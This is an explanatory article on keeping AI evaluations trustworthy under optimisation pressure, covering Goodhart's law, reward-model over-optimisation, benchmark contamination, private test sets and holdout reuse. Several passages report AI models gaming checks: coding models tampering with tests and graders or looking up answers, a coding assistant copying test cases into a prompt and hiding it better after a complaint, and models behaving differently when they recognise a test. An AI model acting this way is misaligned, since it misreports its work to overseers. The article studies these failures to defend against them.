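# Protecting evaluation and measurement from optimisation pressure in AI development

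## Why optimising against a measurement makes it less reliable

AI developers score their systems both to measure how good they are and to improve them, by keeping whatever scores well and dropping the rest. Using a score to improve a system makes it a less reliable measure of the quality it was meant to track. For example, a coding model trained against a set of tests can learn to pass them without writing correct programs. Optimisation pressure is the effect that a process has on a measurement when it keeps or reinforces whatever scores well on it. The process can be training, selection by people, or search by an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools). To keep a measurement trustworthy, developers have to keep some tests, graders, monitors and computing power outside that process.

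### Where scores enter the making of a model

A developer first trains a large neural network to predict text, then usually trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Programming suits this method because unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right output, can score attempts automatically. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of the Qwen models build such tasks. They take a merged change from a public software project and separate the fix from the tests that came with it. They then restore the faulty code and ask the model to repair it. A script runs the tests, and the reward depends on whether they pass. The team keeps a script only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the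 repaired code.

Engineers also use scores to choose between models. They train many versions with different data and settings, compare them, and continue with the best one. Before release they run more tests to report what the model can do and to decide whether it is safe to ship. Even a finished product may use scores, for instance by generating several answers and showing the user the one that a scoring model rates highest.

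Suppose a company has a thousand repair tasks like the Qwen ones. Its engineers may train on seven hundred of them, read the failures and tune against the results as often as they like. These tasks are the *development set*. Another two hundred form a *gate test*. When the engineers submit a new version to it, they learn little beyond whether that version may replace the current one. The last hundred form a *sealed test*, which is used only to report the result and never to make choices during development. The *grader* turns an output into a score. Here it is the script that runs the unit tests, but it can also be a model or a person. A *monitor* looks for misbehaviour, for example by checking the model's command history for attempts to edit the tests.

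Machine-learning competitions have long divided their data in a similar way. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes a public training set, a private validation set for the public ranking, and a private test set for the final result. The organisers need the test set because participants can overfit to the validation questions without ever seeing them, using only the information "did I do better than before".

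### Goodhart's law

The general principle carries the name of the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together:

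- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching anything.
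- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

All four can occur in the coding example. One version of the model may pass a few more tests than another by luck. Heavy training may produce programs so unlike ordinary ones that we can no longer learn much about them from the tests. An engineer may delete the hardest tests, and the model may learn to do so itself.

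### Reward hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without accomplishing the intended task. It includes two kinds of behaviour that need different remedies. A model can exploit a flawed test. For example, if the tests for a sorting function try only three lists, a program that stores the three answers will pass. A model can also tamper with the test, by deleting the case that fails or editing the script so that it always reports success. More and better-hidden test cases help against exploitation but not against tampering. Preventing tampering requires a grader that the model cannot write to.

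A model that looks up the answer doesn't quite fit either description, because it leaves the test intact and its program may even be correct. But its score no longer measures its ability to solve the problem. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore defined cheating in late 2025 by the evaluator's intent, rather than by what the model understood or which written rule it broke.

The Qwen Team counted such behaviour in one of its own models during training, after closing several known loopholes. An automated review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts, tampering with the evaluation machinery in about 8% and with the tests themselves in about 4%. Attempts with tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because the model tampered when it could not solve the task. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all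 attempts.

The team then compared a model trained on test results alone with one whose training also penalised shortcuts flagged by a monitor. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the model without the penalty passed about 78% of tasks, but more than half of those passes involved a flagged shortcut. The penalised model passed about 66%, and almost none of those passes involved one. Anyone comparing only the pass rates would have picked the wrong model. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the penalised model was trained against the same monitor that was used to check its passes for shortcuts.

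Does rewarding wrong answers also make a model worse, or does it only inflate the score? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the condition for a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method of the coding example.) Write $p$ for the share of answers that the grader accepts and $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

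$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mark rates of change. In words, correctness falls once the drift towards wrong answers outweighs the growth in acceptance. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the wrong share rises from 10% to 50%, correct answers drop from 54% to 45% and the reward curve looks excellent throughout.

Optimising against a measurement does not always make it less reliable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a replacement set of about a hundred per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and in the main model close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. On fresh tasks, though, the group with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead,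 with an upper bound of 0.75. The errors were present from the first steps and did not grow, which suggests that training rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ways to exploit the tests. The experiment covers only 400 training steps and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are far smaller and less inventive than the agents that search for solutions online.

Nobody can tell from the training record alone which of these two outcomes occurred. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every program that the tests accept is correct with one where some accepted programs are wrong. The tests return the same verdicts in both cases, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. The proof assumes that the record holds no evidence about correctness except the tests' verdicts. A person who reads the programs adds further evidence, so their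 reading is an audit from outside the loop.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard quantitative account. It examines how the true score changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores from one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the true scores. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

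Their simplest method was best-of-$n$ sampling: generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. The gold score of the chosen answers followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the model's average answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's normal output. It grows slowly, from 0 at $n=1$ to about 6 at $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n=60{,}000$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces the gain. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak would come at roughly 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula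 using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Noise alone explains the disappointing size of the gain but not the fall. If true quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

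With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real however hard one selects, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant. A proxy that learned from ordinary answers may have picked up that longer ones tend to be better. Selecting mildly on that proxy would then yield fuller answers, but selecting harder would yield padding. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a related result mathematically: when large errors are common enough compared with large differences in true quality, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scorers.

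The study had limits that matter more now than in 2022. It used a model as its ground truth, and Gao and colleagues considered the systems involved too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warned that the curve might break down once systems could do so. The tampering the Qwen Team recorded is an example of such manipulation.

Later work has supported the general finding but added conditions to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the problem persists in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, fits there too.

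The grader's quality strongly affects how reliable the reward remains during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in which a model grades answers against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the score from a stronger reference panel peaked at step 200. With a better grader, the panel's score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

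The amount of data behind the grader also counts, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. They derive that the attainable true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL. The safe amount of optimisation therefore rises only with the logarithm of the data: each doubling of the comparisons buys the same small extension. Their measurements fit this well, but they fit a plain $\log M$ almost equally well, and the truth was again a reward model.

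Stronger optimisation against an imperfect measurement does not always make true performance fall within the range that people use. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-$n$ to robot control with deliberately imperfect graders. Across all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% at $n=1$ to 47.0% at $n=75$, compared with 49.8% with a perfect grader. The gain was usually smaller than the grader's scores indicated, but some groups of tasks got worse, which the average hides. In one group of safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as $n$ went from 30 to 75.

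### Five routes by which pressure reaches a measurement

A reserved test can become unreliable even if nobody trains on it. Optimisation pressure can reach it in five ways, and each needs its own barrier.

1. Test contents enter development. Questions or answers turn up in training data, or an agent finds them while it works. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% once it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. The barrier is to keep reserved tasks and their solutions unpublished, out of training data and beyond the agent's reach.

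2. Scores guide repeated choices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when a developer tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts each one that beats the current best on a noisy test. On average the developer accepts about four, and the reported score climbs by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. The true gain is zero. Limiting how often a reserved test runs, and how much each run reveals, blocks this route.

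3. The system can reach the grader. An agent that can run code may be able to read the expected outputs or overwrite its own score. The coding benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the agent's program under an account that can do neither, and shuts down the agent's processes before it computes the reward. The general barrier is a grader in a separate environment, with no permissions that the tested system can use.

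4. Graders share errors with the training signal. If the judge that guided training likes long answers and the judge on the reserved test likes them too, fresh questions will not expose the fault. Chen and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the portion of the training judge's bias that the second judge shares. The reserved test then misstates the true gain by $\lambda$ times the change in that bias. A different model does not guarantee a low $\lambda$: they cite a case in which judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. What blocks the route is a grader with unrelated errors, such as an executable check or an expert panel, together with monitors whose verdicts never enter training.

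5. Evaluation runs short of resources. Testing competes with training for the same computers and staff, and a test with fewer tasks or repeats gives a noisier score, which enlarges the false gains from repeated selection. Direct evidence of this is thin. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that the systems propose and keep changes to themselves. They found that 60% evaluated on tasks that had played no part in selection, while only 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns. A rerun costs about as much as the original experiment, which may be part of the reason, though the study does not establish it. The barrier is reserved evaluation compute: capacity that may go only to evaluation and that the process under evaluation cannot draw on.

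## Choosing which tests to reserve and keeping their contents out of development

To reserve the right tests, a team first needs a list of the measurements that its decisions depend on. The easiest way to make one is to go through the decisions and write down every number that could change each of them. The company in the coding example decides which training runs to continue, which version replaces the current one, when to release it and what performance to report. Besides official benchmarks, its list will probably include measurements such as a judge model's ratings of code style, a monitor's alarm rate and the share of suggestions that users keep.

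Each measurement then gets one use: development, gate or sealed. A task can later move from sealed to gate use, or from gate to development, but it can't move back, because hiding a task again doesn't undo what engineers learned from it. The company should also split its repair tasks by software project, because tasks from the same project share code and conventions, so training on one helps with the others.

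The list also records which people and software have access to each test. The software includes logging services, coding assistants that read the company's files, and programs that assemble training data. Each test's questions, solutions, model outputs and scores need separate entries. Someone who has seen only the questions can still write similar ones for training.

### What hiding a test prevents

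Contamination means that information about the answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability under test. The organisers of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that private benchmarks make it "impossible by design", because a model cannot train on a test it has never seen. This is too optimistic. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination, and a private test set prevents only the direct type:

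- *Direct*: the task itself is in the training data, possibly as a paraphrase or translation.
- *Derivative*: the training data contains the material from which someone wrote the task. A private repair task that comes from a public bug fix has this problem from the start.
- *Temporal*: the answer became public after someone wrote the task, but before the model's training data ends.
- *Distributional*: the task is new, but it follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
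- *Acquired*: the model finds the answer during the test, for instance online or in a project's version history.

The answer to a test question can be available even when the question is secret. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known that the preprint existed.

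Each of the other types needs its own remedy. The company can counter derivative contamination by building tasks from unpublished code, or tasks that require combining several sources. Recent material helps against temporal contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test built on software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, which the company added because the model might have seen older ones. To check for distributional contamination, testers rename variables, change numbers or add irrelevant details, and compare the scores before and after. A drop larger than chance would explain suggests but doesn't prove that the model relied on the familiar pattern. Acquired contamination depends on what the model can reach during a particular run, so test writers cannot rule it out in advance.

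### How contents leak, and which tools find them

Developers collect training text from much of the public internet, including published tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company examined could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks. The usual safeguard is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that test creators put in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and anyone can later check whether a model can reproduce it.

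It is unclear how well canary strings have worked. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* treats this as a sign that Google trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google doesn't filter by canary and instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. Filtering by question finds copies that have lost their canary, but it misses any benchmark that Google didn't think to include. The commenter would personally have used both methods.

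A canary can also help to reveal a leak from a private set. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, describes a 28-character token that appears both in the public repository and on every private item. A program looks for the exact token $t$ in a model's output, then for near matches $w$, using the similarity

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)},$$

where lev is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other. Two wrong characters give a similarity of 0.93. The weakness is that the same token is public. A model that reproduces it points to a private leak only if its developer never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish for a model trained on the web. A second token that appears only on private items would remove the ambiguity.

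People also translate test questions, discuss them on forums and post worked solutions, usually without the canary. Text matching finds the closest copies, and a common method flags any test item that shares 13 consecutive words with the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses this method to check a comparison of two ways of selecting training text. On one corpus, the audit flagged 161 of 36,934 test items, and removing them changed the difference between the two selection methods only from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points. Word-for-word copying therefore didn't explain the result, but the audit could have missed paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items, which filters of this kind miss, brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level. Access logs don't help either, because people can read the questions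 on a forum without opening the company's files.

Discussing a test can make it recognisable as well as reveal its answers. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that useful benchmarks tend to leave a larger "information footprint" in public data. A model may recognise such a test and behave differently during it.

Leaks inside a company often start with a copy someone made for a good reason. An engineer pastes a failing gate task into a bug ticket, or the test server writes whole questions to a shared log, and months later someone adds tickets and logs to the training data. The access log shows who opened the original file but not where the copy went. A canary survives only if the engineer copies it too, so it works better as a comment within the code than as a header, although a model taking the test can then read it. Text matching works well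 on tickets and logs because most of these copies are verbatim.

Fine-tuning data is harder to check for leaked test content. Teams often write new training examples to address a model's failures. If those failures come from a gate test, the examples can repeat the substance of its questions in entirely new words, and neither canaries nor text matching will reveal it. An access log can at least show that the writer had opened the failures. Giving writers failures from the development set only is safer.

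AI assistants can contaminate a system with test cases without being asked to. One developer's spam classifier, a prompt with a few labelled examples, scored about 75%, so the developer asked a coding assistant to add roughly ten new, varied examples. The assistant copied failing test cases into the prompt, and many of those tests then passed. When the developer complained, it did so again in a way that was harder to spot. The developer later recreated the request 20 times with each of four models. Qwen3-coder copied test cases in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied any, though Sonnet's examples sometimes followed the test cases' templates. Comparing the prompt with the test file would reveal copied cases but probably not examples that follow their templates. An access log would only show that the assistant had read the file, which the developer already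 knew. Reserved tests should therefore stay out of any folder or conversation that an assistant can read.

### Public, semi-private and private test sets

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, uses three levels of secrecy for ARC-AGI, its series of abstract reasoning puzzles. Anyone may use the public tasks for research and development. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so every test sends the questions to the developer. It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, turns off web search, and tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private tasks.

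ARC-AGI-2 has a semi-private set and a private set of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). During the competition, the public standings are based on the semi-private set, and the private set is used to determine the winners at the end, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026). The private set is therefore a sealed test. The semi-private set is closer to a gate test, although entrants learn more from it than whether they passed.

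ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. It verifies a community submission only if the two agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ranges differ because on some versions one set is harder than the other. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between the scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, but the gap becomes hard to interpret once models score close to 100% on both sets.

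Access to FrontierMath is less even, because OpenAI commissioned the core of the benchmark and owns those problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch may test any model on them but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. Early in 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions. When Epoch released a corrected version in June, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentions a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training.

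The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a holdout set isn't unseen if the developer owns the questions. The objection is reasonable, because a developer could pay mathematicians to solve the questions or write similar ones for training. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had held out and 25% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but the easier tiers had only 53 problems with withheld solutions. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points there, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage.

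### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy limits the number of people who can find mistakes in a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total. Outsiders could not have reported most of these errors because they had never seen the problems. Published tests can contain errors too, as SWE-bench Verified shows, but outsiders can look for them. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, describes how people used SWE-bench's public logs to work out how much agents' ability to find fixes in a project's version history had affected the leaderboard. As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request.

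Keeping test questions secret can also leave a model untested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 30-day data retention policy, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than expose the questions under that policy. However, ARC Prize later gave a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

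### Tests without a stored answer

A test's answers cannot leak if nobody knows them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems introduces a pilot set of 14 questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The questions are public, and a program checks each proposed solution. One problem requires a polynomial with a particular property that is easy to verify, but nobody knows how to find such a polynomial. Others require a method that works for every whole number, and the program tests the method on numbers that have no known solution and are too large for brute-force search.

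Epoch sells access to the checking programs and promises everyone the same terms. A developer who buys access can try as many answers as it likes, but a real solution is still a mathematical advance. The main weakness is that the checker might accept an answer that lacks the intended insight. Epoch also has to remove each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the result, so the set gives no score for comparing models. Some problems may have no solution, and because answers must be checked automatically, the set favours concrete questions over work like building theories.

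The coding company could do something similar with bugs that nobody has fixed yet, if it has a program that reproduces each one. It would need strong checks for side effects, because a model could make a bug disappear by removing the feature that contains it.

### Why a random private test can encourage broad improvement

Secrecy can also influence what a developer chooses to work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything people need but has tests for only some of it. The developer wants the highest published score. Write $f(\theta)$ for the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ for the importance of that task in real use. The evaluator wants to maximise

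$$u(\theta)=\sum_f \mu(f)\,f(\theta).$$

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for exactly those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that a published set that omits any task cannot guarantee the best value of $u$, because the developer's model may do badly on an omitted task that is important.

Suppose instead that the evaluator announces only that it will draw one task at random from a private pool. The developer doesn't know what is in the pool, so it trains for whatever it believes might be there. If $\tilde\pi(f)$ is the probability that it assigns to each task, and $\theta^M$ is the model it builds, then

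$$\max_\theta u(\theta)-u(\theta^M)\;\le\;4B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi).$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose that half of what users need is new features, a quarter is bug repair and a quarter is security, and that the evaluator has no security tests. If it publishes its tests, the developer has no reason to work on security. If it keeps them private and the developer expects 60% features, 20% bug repair and 20% security, the developer will work on security anyway. The distance between that expected mix and users' needs is 0.1, so the loss is at most $0.4B$. This bound is loose, and because the loss can never exceed $B$, it is informative only when the distance is below a quarter.

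The argument needs strong assumptions. The developer must know that security matters, be able to measure it and expect the evaluator to test it. In this example the evaluator does not test it, and the incentive disappears if the developer finds out. The developer must also maximise its average score and have beliefs close to what users need. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs are not always measurable or consistent.

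The price is a noisier score. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks from a much larger pool, the variance of the average is about $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores between tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, a one-task result has a standard deviation of 20 points and a 25-task result has one of 4. But every task the evaluator reveals helps the developer to guess the rest of the pool. For a developer whose initial beliefs match real needs, the upper bound on the loss after $t$ rounds grows to

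$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|\mathcal F|},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible tasks. The evaluator can counteract this by adding tests in areas where users report failures.

Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 tasks derived from the results of 48 test takers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The simulated evaluator could test only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and faster with larger $k$. With corrections, it rose and then fell. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so this doesn't show that real companies would respond the same way. Corrections may also be slow in practice, since HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

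### An inventory for the coding model

The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose is a useful model for the company's list. It marks each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. For each "unknown", it records whether nobody can verify the answer, nobody has checked, or the information is confidential. Few published evaluations are this explicit. In an audit of 38 documents, 5% fully reported their controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types.

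| Measurement | Decision | Use | Who and what can see it | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 repair tasks | What to train and tune | Development | All engineers, their coding assistants and the training programs | Not applicable: training uses these tasks openly |
| 200 repair tasks | Whether a new version replaces the current one | Gate | Two evaluation staff and the test server; engineers learn only the decision | Direct: controlled. Derivative: not controlled, because the fixes are public |
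| 100 repair tasks from recent bugs | What performance to report | Sealed | One custodian; the test server, at release only | Direct and temporal: controlled. Distributional: unknown, not yet checked |
| SWE-bench Verified | How to compare with competitors | Development | Everyone | Direct: not controlled |
| Monitor's reports of tampering | Whether to reject a version | Gate | Two evaluation staff; no training programs | Unknown: nobody has searched tickets for copies |
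| Share of suggestions that users keep | Whether to withdraw a release | Intended as gate | All engineers, on a dashboard | Not applicable: no stored answers |

The company planned to use the share of accepted suggestions, in the last row, as a gate, but its engineers see the number every day and can tune the product to raise it. The company should either restrict the dashboard or classify the measurement as development and find another basis for withdrawing a release. The model may also have seen the public fixes for the 200 gate tasks. The evaluation staff could rename the variables and functions in a sample of tasks and check whether the score falls, then gradually replace the tasks with ones from unpublished code.

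The company may also want to compare its model with a competitor's on the sealed tasks. If the competitor's model is available only through an API, running the comparison would send the questions to the competitor. The custodian could use 20 of the 100 tasks for the comparison, then move them to the development set.

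## Limiting how often a reserved test is used and what it reveals

The coding company's engineers never see the 200 tasks in their gate test, but they learn something about those tasks each time they submit a version. If they keep building on the versions that pass, their model gradually becomes tailored to those 200 tasks. This is called overfitting, and it means that the test score rises more than performance on other tasks of the same kind.

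### How a test can show progress when there is none

Any score on a finite test is partly luck. A model that can solve half of all repair tasks will rarely solve exactly half of a particular set of 400. Its score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points.

This luck produces the false progress in the example of 99 useless changes from Chen and colleagues. Their calculation assumes that the luck in each score is independent and follows the same continuous distribution. The 100 scores, one for the original version and 99 for the proposals, are then interchangeable, so the $i$-th score has a chance of $1/i$ of being the highest of the first $i$. The expected number of acceptances is

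$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2.$$

The engineers keep the version with the highest of the 100 scores. If the luck follows a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value, or 6.3 points on the 400-item test, while the original version's score is on average correct. The engineers would record about four successive improvements and a rise from 50% to 56%, but the model would still score 50% on fresh tasks.

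The false gain depends on the number of proposals, regardless of how the engineers group them into rounds. It grows slowly as proposals are added, and 999 of them would produce a false gain of 3.24 standard deviations, or 8.1 points. The false gain is larger on a smaller test, and on the company's 200 gate tasks, 99 useless proposals would produce an apparent gain of 8.9 points.

The size of the false gain depends heavily on the independence assumption. Successive versions of a model usually pass and fail mostly the same tasks, so their chance errors are mostly shared. If any two versions have a 50% pass rate and disagree on 10% of tasks, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The false gain on the 400-item test is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.8}$, which reduces it to about 2.8 points. The number of acceptances stays at about four, because errors that all the versions share don't change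 their order. Chen and colleagues point out that the engineers would accept nothing if the errors were perfectly correlated.

A team can measure the effect in its own process with a null control, as Chen and colleagues recommend. The team runs the same process with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and records how much the score still rises.

### Selection, repetition and adaptation

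A *promotion* replaces the current system with a modified one. It is false if the modified system is no better on the underlying tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes false promotions to three sources.

When engineers test eight candidates in a round and select the best, they tend to favour those whose scores were inflated by luck. Repeated testing also increases the chance of error. If a test wrongly approves a useless change 5% of the time, and engineers test a useless change in each of 20 independent rounds, there is a 64% chance that they will approve at least one. Both problems would occur even with fresh tasks in every round, and statisticians have standard corrections for them. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

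The third source, adaptive dependence, appears only when engineers reuse the same tasks. They design later candidates in response to earlier results, so the candidates depend on the test. The standard corrections then no longer apply, because they are valid only if nobody consulted the test when choosing what to compare.

A competition with 400 yes-or-no questions shows how powerful adaptation can be. A participant who knows nothing submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 56%, as in the null calculation. But the participant can do better by combining them: keep every set that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in the sets that scored below, and submit the majority vote on each question. With $k$ sets and $n$ questions, the expected score is roughly

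$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 sets and 400 questions this is about 65%, from someone who is still guessing. The participant needed only one bit from each score: whether it was above or below half.

Engineers can accidentally inflate their score on a reserved test without seeing its questions. If they try many small changes, keep the ones that happened to raise the score and combine them, the lucky gains add up.

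### The reusable holdout

A holdout is data that analysts set aside for testing. The usual advice is to use it once, but few people do. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents two methods, based on different arguments, for using a holdout many times and still trusting the answers.

The simpler argument counts what the analyst could have learned. If $k$ bits are enough to record everything that the holdout has revealed, there are at most $2^k$ possible records, and so at most $2^k$ models that the analyst could have built in response. Suppose that the holdout would mislead us about any one model, fixed in advance, with probability $\beta$. The chance that it misleads us about any of the possible models is then at most $2^k\beta$. For a pass/fail test with $n$ tasks, a standard inequality turns this into a margin of error at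 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 2,000 tasks, the margin is 3.0 points if the test has revealed nothing, 5.2 points after 10 bits and 13.5 points after 100 bits. An exact score on 2,000 tasks can reveal almost 11 bits, so about nine exact scores can reveal 100 bits, while a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one. These margins are for the worst case, and the error is usually much smaller when the analyst isn't trying to exploit the test.

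Dwork and colleagues apply this argument in a method called SparseValidate. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy is at least 70%. If almost every answer is the same, a short list of the exceptions is enough to reconstruct all the answers, so even a long series of them reveals little about the holdout.

Their other method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

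1. The analyst develops a model on the training data and submits it for checking.
2. The algorithm computes the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they differ, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns a numerical estimate with carefully calibrated random noise.

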